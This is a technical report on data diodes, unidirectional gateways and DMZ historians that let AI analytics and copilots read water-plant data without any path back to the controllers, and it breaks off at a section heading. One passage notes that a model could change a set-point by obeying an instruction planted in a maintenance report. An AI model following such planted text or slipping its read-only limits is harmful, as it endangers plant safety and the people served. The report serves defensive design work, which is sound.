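# Unidirectional gateways and network zones for read-only AI access to industrial plants

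## Plant networks and what read-only access means

A unidirectional gateway copies data out of an industrial plant across a link that physically cannot carry anything back. Outside software can use the data to monitor a process but cannot act on the process through the gateway. A growing share of the software that plant owners want to give access to is AI. Some of it consists of analytics models that forecast demand, detect a failing pump or estimate a quantity that no sensor measures. Most of the rest is copilots, which are language-model assistants that answer questions and advise operators and engineers.

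Analytics models and copilots need plant data, but they usually don't need to operate equipment such as valves. With read-only access, an AI system receives plant data and cannot change anything in the plant. Sometimes this restriction is only a software setting. Whether it holds in a particular plant depends on the underlying network, because most industrial protocols carry readings and commands over the same connection.

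### A water treatment works, layer by layer

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. A hypothetical example is the OT of a water treatment plant that draws river water, disinfects and filters it, and pumps it to a town. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page describes a similar, small-scale research plant in Singapore. Opened in 2015, it passes about 19 litres of water a minute through six stages and has industrial controllers, operator screens and a process database like those of a full-size plant.

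Engineers often draw such a network using the Purdue model, which has levels numbered 0 to 5, with levels 0 to 3 on the OT side. According to Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, the model was originally meant for operations and was later adapted for security.

| Level | At the works | What an AI system can use from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chlorine analyser, tank gauges, dosing pumps, valves | Raw measurements, which normally arrive by way of level 1 |
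| 1 | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) | Live values and set-points; the control program itself, for a copilot that helps engineers |
| 2 | Operator screens and the supervisory server | Alarms, and a record of what operators did |
| 3 | Historian, engineering workstations | Months or years of past readings |
| 4 | Business network | Laboratory results, maintenance orders, energy prices |
| 5 | Cloud services | Weather forecasts; often the computers on which the model runs |

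A PLC is a small rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps and valves according to a stored program. One PLC at the works holds the chlorine dose near a set-point, the target value that operators choose. The supervisory server runs SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software, which gathers values from all the PLCs, shows them on the screens and sends operators' choices back to the PLCs. The historian is a database that stores the time-stamped measurements. *A Dataset to Support Research* describes two networks in the Singapore plant. A ring network carries sensor and actuator data to the relevant PLC, and a separate star network connects the SCADA system to six PLCs, one for each stage.

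iTrust notes that the SCADA system there can take manual control and override the PLCs' programming, so anyone who reaches the SCADA server can in effect control the pumps. The control network is the part of the OT network from which commands can reach controllers. At the works, it includes the PLCs, level 2 and the engineering workstations at level 3.

The works has a demilitarized zone (DMZ) between levels 3 and 4. This buffer network keeps the control and business networks from connecting directly. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that plants consider such a zone. It also advises firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so a level 4 machine cannot connect directly to anything at levels 2, 1 or 0.

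Real utilities are less tidy than the example works, and most are much smaller. Tang, Marron and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity for the Water and Wastewater Sector*, count 49,680 community water systems in the United States. More than half serve 500 people or fewer, and some small utilities have no SCADA and run on manual controls. By contrast, 447 large systems serve nearly half the population. Large utilities may have regional control stations and remote pumping stations that report back over outside telecom networks. The example works is closer in size to these large utilities, which are also the most likely to have AI projects.

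### What the AI system needs

Very few of the proposed uses of AI in water plants require write access. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical daily workload for a language model at a wastewater plant. The lightest version has 80 calls a day: 24 to interpret the state of the process, 12 to diagnose anomalies and remove duplicate alarms, and the rest for forecasts, dosing and aeration advice, equipment health, energy planning, compliance reports and shift handovers. The heaviest version has 360 calls a day, with new plant data every 15 minutes. The middle scenario explicitly leaves final set-points to the PLCs or an automatic process controller. A model that receives new data four times an hour can work from a copy that is some seconds old, so copying the data is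 a realistic option.

Other jobs need historical data more than live values. In *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment*, Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026) present a simulator that lets an operator compare two aeration plans over the next 12 to 36 hours. They trained and tested it on two years of records from one full-scale plant, with 906,815 time steps and 43% of the values missing. The records cover six control variables and five measured ones. If a plant exported only its sensor readings and not its control settings, a model of this kind would lack data it needs.

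A copilot for control engineers needs different information. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) gave theirs the list of input and output signals, the table of device labels, the module configuration and the existing PLC programs. They also had to explain the physical layout of their demonstration plant, a disc-sorting machine, because signal lists don't show where the equipment is. Material like this changes slowly, and an engineer can provide it as files, as happened here, without a live read connection.

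### Why a read travels inward

Modbus, a protocol that dates from 1979 and still links a great many industrial devices, works by request and reply. A client, such as the SCADA server, sends a request, and the device carries it out and answers. The device sends no reading until it receives a request, so a program can't get readings unless it can send packets to the device.

The first byte of the request proper is the function code, which determines what the device does. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) includes a worked example of a write in five bytes. Change the first byte and the same message becomes a read:

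| Request (hexadecimal) | Effect on the device |
|---|---|
| 06 00 01 00 03 | Sets register 2 to the value 3 |
| 03 00 01 00 03 | Returns the contents of three registers, starting at register 2 |

Suppose register 2 in the dosing PLC holds the chlorine set-point. The first message changes how much chlorine goes into the town's water, while the second reports the set-point.

On an ordinary network, the two messages also share a connection. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide V1.0b* (2006) has the client connect to port 502 on the device and recommends keeping the connection open for further requests. A seven-byte header precedes each request and contains a transaction number, a protocol number, a length and a unit identifier, but no user name or password. The guide describes optional access control based on network address. A device that accepts read requests from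 the analytics server's address therefore also accepts write requests from it, unless something else checks the function code. A newer variant, which the Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* page describes, adds encryption-layer protection and digital certificates on port 802. This establishes who is sending a request, but a read request still has to travel inward.

Reads can also cause harm. According to Chipkin's *Modbus TCP MBAP Header and Message Format Reference*, many small devices accept only one or two connections at a time and may turn away the next client. Modbus-IDA recommends that a device at its limit close the oldest unused connection. So an AI client that never sends a write can still leave a maintenance laptop without a connection to a pump controller.

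Newer protocols have better security features, but they don't separate the two directions of communication either. OPC UA, a widely used standard for connecting controllers to higher-level software, presents a device as a tree of objects, variables and methods. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) explains that the methods are functions a client can call to make the machine do something, and that the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving language models tools, can let a model call them. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats a unified interface for data and control as a basic requirement. It probably is one for autonomous systems, but the same interface is a problem for a plant that wants an AI only to read its data. Even when a device sends readings without being asked,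 the connection usually runs over TCP, which requires acknowledgements to come back to the device.

### Five ways to hold an AI system to reading

A plant can tell the model not to write, give it no tool for writing, give it an account that cannot write, use a firewall to block write commands, or remove the network path into the plant. These methods differ in how much has to go wrong before a command gets through.

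If only an instruction in the prompt keeps a model's access read-only, a single error by the model can break that restriction. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a language model proposes interventions in a water treatment process, such as how much to drain and for how long. Its prompt lists the permitted actuators and the prohibited actions, and the framework also checks each proposal with a what-if evaluation. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes a language model with three tools for OPC UA servers: read, write and adjust. The model picks the tool and fills in the arguments, and its system prompt holds the server addresses and possibly credentials. If a plant installed that system and added "only read" to the prompt, the model could still change a set-point by misjudging one tool call or by following an instruction planted in a maintenance report.

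Removing the write and adjust tools is a real improvement, because the model then has no tool with which to carry out a mistaken change. Such a change would now require a failure in the software around the model. Somebody may add a tool that can open its own connection to port 502, or leave in a general one that can, such as the ability to run code. The tools in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* can sit on a central server that equips language models in several departments, which is convenient, but one change there can alter what all of them can do. Kersting and Benndorf limit their copilot with four successive levels: text only, code on request, compilation, and deployment to the PLC. An engineer has to trigger compilation and confirm deployment. This is a sensible design for an engineering tool, but the route to the controller exists, and the application's own code controls access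 to it.

With a read-only account, the historian or OPC UA server rejects any write from the AI system's login, so the restriction does not depend on the AI software. An attacker who fully controls the AI system still needs another credential, a flaw in the server or an administrator's mistake to write data. Plain Modbus cannot support read-only accounts because its messages do not identify a user.

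A firewall adds a separate device to the path. Real Time Automation, a maker of industrial network products, notes that firewalls can inspect the port, the address and the command in a Modbus packet. The works could therefore pass function codes 1 to 4, which only read, and drop everything else. A list of permitted codes is safer than a list of blocked ones, which could miss code 23, which reads and writes in a single request, or code 8, which includes a diagnostic command that can stop a device on a serial line from responding. The rule fails if someone writes it badly or loosens it for a contractor and forgets to restore it, or if the firewall's software has a vulnerability. NIST calls appropriate configuration essential and reports considerable variation in how plants handle traffic leaving the control network. The order of these two methods is debatable, since a carefully kept account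 on the historian may well be safer than a neglected firewall, and a plant can use both.

The remaining method is hardware with no inward path, such as a data diode, which can physically carry data in only one direction. To send a command into the plant, someone has to change the equipment on site or find another route in. NIST lists such hardware as the alternative to a firewall and adds that a unidirectional gateway between levels 2 and 3 may protect everything below it from an attack from a higher level.

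In this report, "hard enforcement" refers only to limits that hold because no signal can travel inward over the link, whatever the software on either side does. Instructions, tool lists, accounts and firewall rules leave a working inward path and depend on correctly configured software to prevent its use. These controls may work reliably for years, but somebody has to keep checking them, and a single update can invalidate the last check.

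### Non-interference

A plant wants hard enforcement to ensure that nothing the AI system does can change what the control network receives. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave a precise version of this idea in *Security Policies and Security Models* and called it non-interference. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second group can see.

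Their test is a kind of thought experiment. Write down everything that every user of the system did, in order. Cross out every action by the first group and run the system again from the start. If the second group sees exactly the same outputs both times, and would do so for every possible list of actions, the first group does not interfere with it. In symbols, with *w* for the full list, *p*(*w*) for the list after the crossing-out, and out for what a user *u* in the second group sees at the end:

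$$\mathrm{out}_u(w) = \mathrm{out}_u(p(w))$$

At the plant, the first group is the AI system and the second is everything on the control network. If the AI system could send any messages at all for a day, and the same day were then rerun with it disconnected, the PLCs, screens and SCADA server must receive the same messages in both runs.

This requirement is stricter than "no writes". An AI client that polls the dosing PLC violates it even if it never sends function code 6, because the PLC receives read requests that it would not otherwise have received. A firewall that passes only reads fails for the same reason. Most of these read requests are harmless, but the case of the laptop that lost its connection shows why the stricter requirement is useful. It applies in one direction only, since the plant is supposed to influence the AI system continuously.

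Goguen and Meseguer separated the policy, which states what must not influence what, from the system meant to satisfy it. They pointed out that someone must check both the design and whether the actual code matches it. Doing this for a firewall would mean checking all of its software and every set of rules it will ever run, while a one-way link requires checking only one piece of hardware, and the result still holds when the software on either side changes.

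Under their definition, non-interference need not carry over from one step to the next. The AI system may have no influence on the PLCs across the network but still influence an operator, who reads its advice on a screen and then turns the chlorine up. Goguen and Meseguer allowed for such chains and meant their method to cover systems with manual parts. *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, a 1992 report from SRI International, where they had worked, gives what Reid considers probably the accepted treatment of these chains. The works should therefore limit its claim to the link. The hardware can guarantee that no message from the AI system reaches the control network, but it does not affect what the operator does with the advice.

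## How a one-way link carries plant data

A data diode meets the non-interference requirement by omitting the hardware needed to send data back into the plant. An optical fibre connects a light source inside the plant to a light sensor outside. The outside end has no light source, and the inside end has no sensor, so no software running outside can send data back over the link.

A one-way link also blocks replies, which almost all network software relies on. Most of the engineering in the link goes into getting data across when the sender can never receive confirmation that any of it arrived.

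### The hardware

Ordinary fibre equipment sends on one fibre and receives on another, so the simplest way to build a diode is to leave one fibre out. Stevens did this at Australia's defence research organisation with off-the-shelf transceivers, which turn electrical network signals into light and back (*An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, 1999). Anyone can check the direction by seeing which fibre is missing. Stevens warned against transceivers that use a single fibre for both directions. An inspector has to rule out tampering too, since someone could replace the receiver's light sensor with a part that also emits light.

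The sending transceiver would not work unless it detected light at its own receive port, so Stevens added a third transceiver on the sending side just to supply that light. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, used a fibre splitter instead, in a build that cost about $70 in parts. The splitter passes some of the transmitted light to the receiver and loops the rest back to the sender, whose Ethernet port would otherwise fail to start the link. They covered the receiver's transmit port with electrical tape.

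Purpose-built diodes use the same principle in a sealed box. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes one from the Dutch company Fox Crypto. A photocell in the box turns light from the sending network into an electrical signal. That signal drives a single light source, which feeds the one fibre to the receiving network. The port on the receiving side cannot take input. The box has no firmware, memory or settings, so nobody can reconfigure it. It comes in 1 and 10 Gbit/s versions.

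The power supply could also open a path back into the plant. The Fox diode's port on the sending side emits light so that the plant's equipment detects a working link. If someone on the receiving side could switch the diode's power off and on, this light would blink in step, and malicious software inside the plant could read the blinks as a message. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh therefore require a power supply that nobody can control from the receiving network.

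The servers at each end need separate management connections for a similar reason. Story and den Besten connected their two test computers with an ordinary Ethernet cable so that one could control the other during experiments. This was harmless in a laboratory, but in a plant the cable would be a two-way route around the diode. Managing both servers from one screen would require the same kind of connection.

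### Diodes and gateways

A diode on its own only carries pulses of light. A unidirectional gateway adds a server and software on each side so that ordinary plant systems can use the link. Waterfall Security, which makes such gateways, quotes a NIST definition in which the hardware cannot send anything back and the software "replicates databases and emulates protocol servers and devices". BAE Systems describes the diode in its own product as a one-way fibre repeater, with separate transfer applications running on servers on either side.

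Vendors use the word "diode" more loosely than this. Isode, a messaging software company, uses it for an appliance that passes XML messages in one direction and enforces that direction at the application level. This isn't hard enforcement, because it depends on software. Some gateways also have hardware that staff can physically reverse to send updates in, so these links don't permanently block inward traffic. A plant should therefore ask a vendor which component blocks inward traffic and whether anything can change that component.

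### From military secrets to industrial plants

Early designs were meant to let a military network with classified data receive messages from a less secret network without leaking anything back. *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) describes a US Naval Research Laboratory device, first proposed in 1993, that tries to do this while keeping acknowledgements. Software on the secret side could leak information by varying how quickly it acknowledges each message. The Pump therefore stores each incoming message in a buffer and sends its own acknowledgement after a random delay based on how fast the secret side has recently been working. It then forwards the message separately.

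The Pump confirms delivery to the sender, which requires a narrow return channel. Stevens treats the diode as the limiting case, where that channel has no capacity. When a plant exports data, the sender is the control network, so the acknowledgements would travel inward. A delayed acknowledgement is very unlikely to open a valve, but its timing still depends on what happens outside the control network. A Pump would therefore fail the strict test of rerunning the day with the AI system disconnected.

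Stevens also saw that the same diode hardware can protect the sending network, as long as the data is not secret from the receivers. Users on the receiving side can do what they like with their copy without affecting the original. The sending side also decides what to send, since nobody outside can ask it for more.

Jones and Bowersox's 2006 paper, *Secure Data Export and Auditing using Data Diodes*, applied this to election offices, which have to publish results without exposing the computers that count the votes. They rejected the Pump because even a single bit in the wrong direction could signal to corrupt software that nobody was watching. They also rejected fibre-optic devices, because an observer can't tell which way the data flows without taking them apart. Their own diode had fewer than 20 simple components, including two red LEDs and matching light sensors, and fitted in a mint tin.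 It worked reliably at 9,600 baud, about 960 bytes a second. Stevens thought looking at the fibre was enough, and for a plant's own engineers it probably is, but Jones and Bowersox had in mind election observers, who may know very little about electronics.

### What a product evaluation covers

Several diodes have certificates under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The manufacturer writes a security target, which lists what the product protects against and under what conditions. A laboratory then checks the product against that target, which can be very narrow. The evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, describes how thorough the check was. The highest level requires a formal model and proof as well as tests.

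The Fox diode's security target claims EAL7 with two additions. Its central rule is that information may flow only from the sending side to the receiving side. A device this simple is a good candidate for such a deep check. The target also assumes that the power supply is safe from interference, that the site physically protects the box, and that the two networks have no other connection. If a contractor plugs in a modem on the plant side, the certificate remains valid but the plant no longer meets its conditions.

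Security evaluations usually exclude the software. NIAP's *Validation Report Tenix Datagate, Inc. Interactive Link Data Diode Device Version 2.1* (2005), from the US government's evaluation programme, covers a hardware diode at EAL7. It explains that the servers and software on both sides contain no security functions and were there only to make the transfer work. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems also states that its EAL7+ certificate applies to the hardware platform. Excluding the software is reasonable for the one-way claim, because a bug in the servers cannot create a light source. But the certificate gives no assurance that the data arrives complete, or that the gateway software is free of flaws that an attacker on the same side could exploit.

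A plant should also check which side the evaluation was meant to protect. The Tenix evaluation covered only the secrecy of data on the receiving network, whereas the Fox target also claims to protect the integrity of the sending network. The two protections overlap, because the Tenix evaluators could show that no secrets leak back only by showing that no signal gets back to the sending side, which is also what a plant needs. But a plant that relies on the Tenix report has to make the argument for integrity itself.

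### Why ordinary connections fail

TCP, which carries most network traffic, begins with a handshake. The client sends an opening packet and waits for the server to answer before sending any data. The sender then keeps a copy of the data it sends until the receiver acknowledges it. Across a diode, the server's answer never arrives, so the client retries a few times and gives up without sending any readings.

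The protocols that run on top of TCP have the same problem. As commsvr's *UA Part 14* explains, in the usual client-server form of OPC UA, the client must set up a session before any data can move, and traffic then flows both ways. MQTT, a lightweight protocol that many sensors and cloud services use, also needs two-way traffic, though it is often described as "publish and subscribe", which sounds one-way. The OASIS standard requires "ordered, lossless, bi-directional" connections, and an MQTT sender has to connect to a server and get an answer before it can publish anything.

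Some handshakes happen at an even lower level. Before a computer sends to an address on its local network, it normally broadcasts a request to find out which machine has that address. The reply cannot come back through a diode, so Story and den Besten entered the receiver's hardware address by hand. Jones and Bowersox used an old-fashioned serial port instead of USB or Ethernet, which both need low-level replies.

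A one-way link can use UDP, a simple protocol that sends independent packets, called datagrams, and expects no reply. UDP does not number the packets, resend them or slow down when the receiver falls behind, so the gateway software has to make up for these missing functions.

### One chlorine reading

A gateway completes the handshakes separately on each side, so they don't have to cross the one-way link. Suppose the water treatment plant installs a gateway, and the plant's chlorine analyser measures 0.82 milligrams per litre. The dosing PLC stores this as the whole number 82 in register 5.

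1. The gateway's inside server connects to the PLC over Modbus, like any other client on the control network, and sends the read request 03 00 04 00 01. The PLC replies with 03 02 00 52, in which the last two bytes are the number 82 in hexadecimal.
2. The inside software throws away the Modbus wrapping and keeps the value. It adds an identifier for the tag (the name under which the plant stores a measurement), the time and a mark for the quality of the reading. Suppose that the result takes up 40 bytes.
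3. It packs this sample with 24 others into a 1,000-byte datagram, gives the datagram a serial number and sends it across the diode.
4. The outside server checks the serial number, repairs any losses it can, and unpacks the samples into its own table of current values.
5. The outside server also runs an imitation of the original source, such as a Modbus device or an OPC UA server. An AI system connects to the imitation, completes a perfectly normal handshake with it, and reads 0.82.

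The AI system never exchanges a packet with the PLC. Requesting the chlorine level a thousand times a second adds load to the outside server but not to the PLC, because only the inside server's settings determine how often the PLC gets a request. An AI client therefore cannot use up a small device's connections. If the AI system sends a write command, the outside server can reject it or, at worst, change its own copy, which the next update from the plant corrects. Rejecting the command is better, because the wrong value could mislead other clients in the meantime.

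The arrangement is also inconvenient because the AI system can read only the tags that somebody has set up on the inside server. If a model needs the pump's vibration readings too, someone with access to the control network has to add them.

Whole databases can cross in a similar way. Stevens outlined a method in which the sender transfers a full copy, then records and sends each later change, which the receiver applies to its copy. Commercial databases usually require replies from their replicas, so the gateway must act as the replica on the inside and as the original on the outside. A lost change is more serious than a lost chlorine reading, since the copy stays wrong until another change or a fresh full copy corrects it.

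### Live values, files and event messages

Some sources don't need this kind of translation. OPC UA has a second mode, PubSub, in which a device sends out its values without waiting for anyone to connect. commsvr's *Underlying Transport over UDP* describes how a PubSub message travels directly as the content of a UDP datagram, so the message can cross a diode largely unchanged.

With a one-way link, the sender and receiver must agree on much more beforehand. CODESYS's *OPC PubSub* describes a version for its PLC programming software in which the order and types of the values are fixed in advance and each message must fit in one 1,500-byte frame. Each message contains a complete set of values, whereas other versions may send only the changes. This suits a one-way link because the next message fully replaces a lost one. At 8 bytes per value, a frame holds about 180 values, so a plant with 20,000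 tags would need more than 100 different messages for one full update.

File transfer suits data that changes slowly, such as last month's readings or the PLC programs that an engineering copilot needs. Syslog, the usual format for event messages from network equipment and servers, traditionally runs over UDP, so it needs no conversion. The three differ most in what happens when a packet is lost.

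| Format | Typical content | Effect of one lost packet | How the receiver finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPC UA PubSub over UDP | Current values, sent in cycles | Some tags miss one update | Gap in the sequence numbers, if the sender includes them |
| File transfer | Histories, reports, PLC programs | The whole file may be unusable | Checksum or missing serial number |
| Syslog over UDP | Alarms, logins, faults | The event is gone | Often not at all, because numbering is optional |

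Syslog deserves more protection against loss than its small volume suggests. A model that forecasts chlorine demand can easily tolerate a missing reading, but one that detects intruders may depend on a single login message.

### Finding and repairing losses

Serial numbers let the receiver notice a gap. The header in the OPC Foundation's *7.2.4.4 NetworkMessage* has an optional 16-bit sequence number, which counts to 65,535 and then starts again at 0. To handle the restart, the OPC Foundation's *7 PubSub mappings* has the receiver compute

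$$(\text{new} - 1 - \text{last}) \bmod 65{,}536$$

If the last message was number 65,535 and the next to arrive is number 2, the result is 2, because messages 0 and 1 are missing. A result between 16,384 and 49,152 is invalid because the message could be either early or late. At 800 messages a second, a sender uses 16,384 numbers in about 20 seconds. After a longer interruption, the receiver has to use the timestamps instead of the counter to determine how much is missing.

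The receiver can't detect a loss from serial numbers until a later message arrives. If the link fails, the outside server may keep showing 0.82 as the current chlorine level for hours. The inside server should send a message at regular intervals even when no value has changed, and the outside server should mark its values as stale when no message arrives. Stevens suggested that the sender regularly transmit a summary of everything it has sent, which the receiver can compare with what it has.

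The simplest way to deal with lost or corrupted data is to send it more than once. Nilsen (1997) patented a method, described in *Method for transferring data from an unsecured computer to a secured computer*, that sends everything twice and gives a warning on the receiving side if both copies contain errors. Jones and Bowersox repeated their election results in an endless stream, so a receiver that missed a number would get it on the next round. Such repetition works well for a small set of results that no longer change, but less well for a plant whose readings change every second.

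Erasure codes need much less extra data. The sender takes a block of packets, say 100, and computes parity packets from them. With one parity packet, which could be the sum of all the others, the receiver can recover a single missing packet by subtraction. With ten, it has ten different equations and can solve for any ten or fewer missing packets. The receiver uses the serial numbers to identify which packets are missing.

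When a loss is too large for the code to repair, the data has to be sent again. In Stevens's prototype, the sending side keeps a copy of every file and message. A program on the receiving side lists the serial numbers that failed to arrive, and a person takes the list to the sending side, because sending it electronically would require a return channel. Plants can avoid the list by resending on a schedule, such as sending all of the previous day's readings again every night. A plant with 20,000 tags that produces 40 bytes a second for each has about 69 gigabytes to resend, which a 500 Mbit/s link can carry in less than 20 minutes.

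### How much parity is enough

The same plant's 20,000 samples a second amount to 800,000 bytes a second, or 6.4 Mbit/s before overhead. In 1,000-byte packets, that is 800 packets a second, or eight blocks of 100. An erasure code that adds ten parity packets to each block raises the total to 880 packets a second, or about 7 Mbit/s, not counting network headers.

Suppose each packet has a 1% chance of being lost, independently of the others. Without parity, a block arrives complete only if all 100 of its packets do, and the probability of that is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The other 63% of blocks lose at least one packet, so about five blocks per second are incomplete.

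With parity, a block is beyond repair only if at least 11 of its 110 packets are lost:

$$P = \sum_{k=11}^{110} \binom{110}{k}\, 0.01^{k}\, 0.99^{110-k} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-8}$$

With 10% more data sent, the plant loses 1.7 blocks in 100 million, or about one every 84 days at eight blocks a second. Sending every packet twice would double the data and still lose both copies of some packet about every 12 seconds.

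This result depends heavily on the assumption that packets are lost independently. If the code and the 1% average loss stay the same but packets disappear in runs of 20, a run begins about once every 2,000 packets, or every 2.3 seconds. Nearly every run removes more than ten packets from a single block, so the plant would lose a block about every 2.3 seconds instead of every 84 days.

Story and den Besten recorded which packets were lost in 400,000 test transfers and found that the lost packets were usually next to each other or close together. The largest cluster contained 109 lost packets. They conclude that a sender should place redundant data at some distance from the data it protects.

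One way to do this is to assign the packets to several blocks in turn. If the works spreads its packets over 11 blocks, a run of 109 lost packets removes at most ten from each, and the code can repair them all as long as no others are lost nearby. Readings still leave at once, and only repaired ones arrive late, by up to 1.4 seconds, because the receiver has to wait for the parity packets at the end of the 11 blocks. Repetition also handles runs of losses better if the copies are far enough apart. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, sends 100 packets and then the same 100 again, so it can recover from the loss of up to 100 in a row.

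The assumed 1% loss, however, is very pessimistic for a short fibre with no other traffic on it. Story and den Besten traced 99.99% of their losses to the receiving program, which emptied its buffer too slowly. The remaining loss, somewhere in the network hardware or the operating system, came to about one packet in 50 million and affected eight of the 400,000 transfers. Each transfer carried one gigabit, which the example plant takes about two and a half minutes to produce. If such losses depend on the amount of data, one would occur at the plant roughly every 90 days.

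### Measured speed and reliability

Story and den Besten tested four programs on a pair of small Linux computers, sending one gigabit of random data 10,000 times in each configuration.

| Program and setting | Transfers that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| netcat, which has no protection against loss | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast without error correction or rate limit | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
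| UDPcast, 32 parity packets for every 128, at most 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi with 2% repair data (its default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi with 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode, everything sent twice | 100% | 2.35 s |

The fastest setting without a failure, lidi with 50% repair data, works out to about 620 Mbit/s, nearly a hundred times what the example plant needs. Ten thousand gigabits is about 18 days of the plant's data, so the perfect scores are encouraging but don't show that a system can run for years without losing data.

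The amounts of repair data are much larger than the 10% in the worked example, again because losses cluster. When lidi's receiver fell behind during a transfer, it typically dropped more than 50 packets. With 2% repair data, 71 of 79 such transfers failed, while with 50%, all 93 succeeded.

A faster receiver helps more than a better error-correcting code. Story and den Besten wrote a simple test program with no error correction that received at up to 500 Mbit/s. When one thread both read from the network and wrote the data out, only 33% of transfers succeeded. With a second thread for the writing, all 10,000 did. They also found that slowing the sender down can cause more transfers to fail, since the single-threaded version succeeded in 99.6% of transfers with no speed limit. Stevens had recommended longer pauses between packets for a receiver that can't keep up, so a plant should test how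 sender speed affects transfers on its own equipment.

Larger buffers are the other simple remedy. Stevens recommended them in 1999, citing colleagues' experiments that reached 98% of the capacity of a 10 Mbit/s link without loss. By default, Linux gives a receiving program a 213-kilobyte buffer, which covers a pause of at most a quarter of a second at the example plant's 880 packets a second. If the program stalls for 0.3 seconds, it loses about 50 packets in a row, five times as many as the ten parity packets can replace. A buffer of 8.4 megabytes, the larger size that Story and den Besten tested, would cover more than nine seconds.

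These results come from inexpensive hardware and free software. Commercial gateways may do better, but Story and den Besten note that vendors publish no reliability figures, so a buyer has to ask for them or measure reliability themselves. A simple acceptance test is to send numbered packets at several times the expected rate for a few weeks, while the outside server is busy answering queries, and count the ones that don't arrive.

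The published tests timed whole transfers and did not measure the delay of a single reading. For a chlorine reading, the delay should be short. The reading may wait up to a second for the next poll and, in the rare case of a repair, another 1.4 seconds for the parity packets. The fibre adds almost no delay.

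## Copying plant data to a historian in a demilitarized zone

The usual alternative to a one-way link is a pair of firewalls with a second historian in the demilitarized zone (DMZ) between them. This replica receives a copy of each new measurement from the plant. The copilot and all other users outside the control network query the replica and have no connection to the original. In *Strategies For Getting Information From The Control Network*, Middleton (2023) calls the two-firewall DMZ best practice. A single firewall without a DMZ is also common, and Middleton describes it as simpler to manage but less isolated.

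Middleton works for AVEVA, an industrial software company whose PI System is a widely used historian. The PI System's public manuals give enough detail to work out which machine opens each connection and what could travel back along it.

### From the PLC to the copilot

If the water treatment plant uses the PI System for both historians, a chlorine reading of 0.82 crosses four links to reach a language model in the cloud.

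| Data moves from | Who opens the connection | Port | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC to plant historian | Collection software in the control network | 502 on the PLC, 5450 on the historian | None for plain Modbus; permission to write to the historian |
| Plant historian to replica | Replication software on the plant historian's computer | 5450 on the replica | Read on the plant historian; read and write on the replica |
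| Replica to copilot server | Copilot server on the business network | 443 on the replica's web interface | An account that can read selected tags |
| Copilot server to language model | Copilot server | 443 at the model's provider | A key from the provider |

Software that delivers data to a PI historian or requests data from it always opens the connection, according to AVEVA's *Ensure that all required ports are open*. The direction of the replication link therefore depends on where the plant installs the replication software. If the software runs on the plant historian's computer, it connects out to the replica and pushes data. If it runs on the replica's computer, it connects in to the plant historian and pulls data. AVEVA's *Diagram of hardware connection* recommends pushing because it performs better and causes fewer problems during network outages. Pushing is also more secure because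 pulling requires the plant-side firewall to admit connections from the DMZ.

The location of the replication software also determines where its credentials are stored. According to AVEVA's *List of access permissions for PI to PI TCP/IP interface*, the software needs to read tags on the plant historian and to read and write them on the replica. If it runs inside the plant, both logins stay there, and an intruder who takes over the replica finds no stored login for the control network. If it runs in the DMZ, the same intruder also gets a login for the plant historian, though that login should be read-only. According to AVEVA, a PI historian can also identify software by its application name and its computer's name or address, but these aren't secret, so they give weaker protection than a password or certificate.

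In Middleton's diagrams, the business network, the DMZ and the plant have separate user directories, so a password from the business network does not work in the plant. A shared directory would let people log in once for all three, but it requires more connections between the networks.

A newer product, PI System Connector 3, adds a relay program called a broker. The connector in the plant opens a connection to port 5671 on a broker in the DMZ, and the broker passes the data to the replica or to another broker. AVEVA's *Understand destination options* recommends at most three brokers in a row, which is enough for a company with several buffer networks.

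Some plants copy their data to a cloud service and have the copilot query it there. AVEVA states that its agent for copying the data needs outbound connections to port 443 at the cloud service and, if it runs on a separate machine from the historian, to port 5450 on the historian. The agent should read from the replica historian in the demilitarized zone, since connecting it to the plant historian would give software in the control network a direct link to the internet.

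### When the link drops

If the replica or the network fails, buffering software on the plant side stores new measurements and later sends them in chronological order, as AVEVA explains in *Learn about buffering*. AVEVA warns that without buffering, the plant permanently loses any data collected during the outage. According to AVEVA's *Caching*, PI System Connector 3 starts writing to disk when live data has waited in memory for 30 seconds, when older data has waited for 90 seconds, or after three failed attempts to send.

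The example plant produces 800,000 bytes a second, so a four-hour outage leaves 11.5 gigabytes to send. Over a 50 Mbit/s link, the replica needs about 35 minutes to catch up, including the time to send new data that arrives meanwhile. If the oldest data goes first, the latest chlorine value in the replica is four hours old when the link returns. During those 35 minutes, a copilot has to check the timestamp before it reports a value as "the current chlorine level".

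The replica acknowledges the data it receives, so the sender fills any gap in the replica's data automatically, without the scheduled or manual resend that a one-way link needs.

### What the copilot can do with the replica

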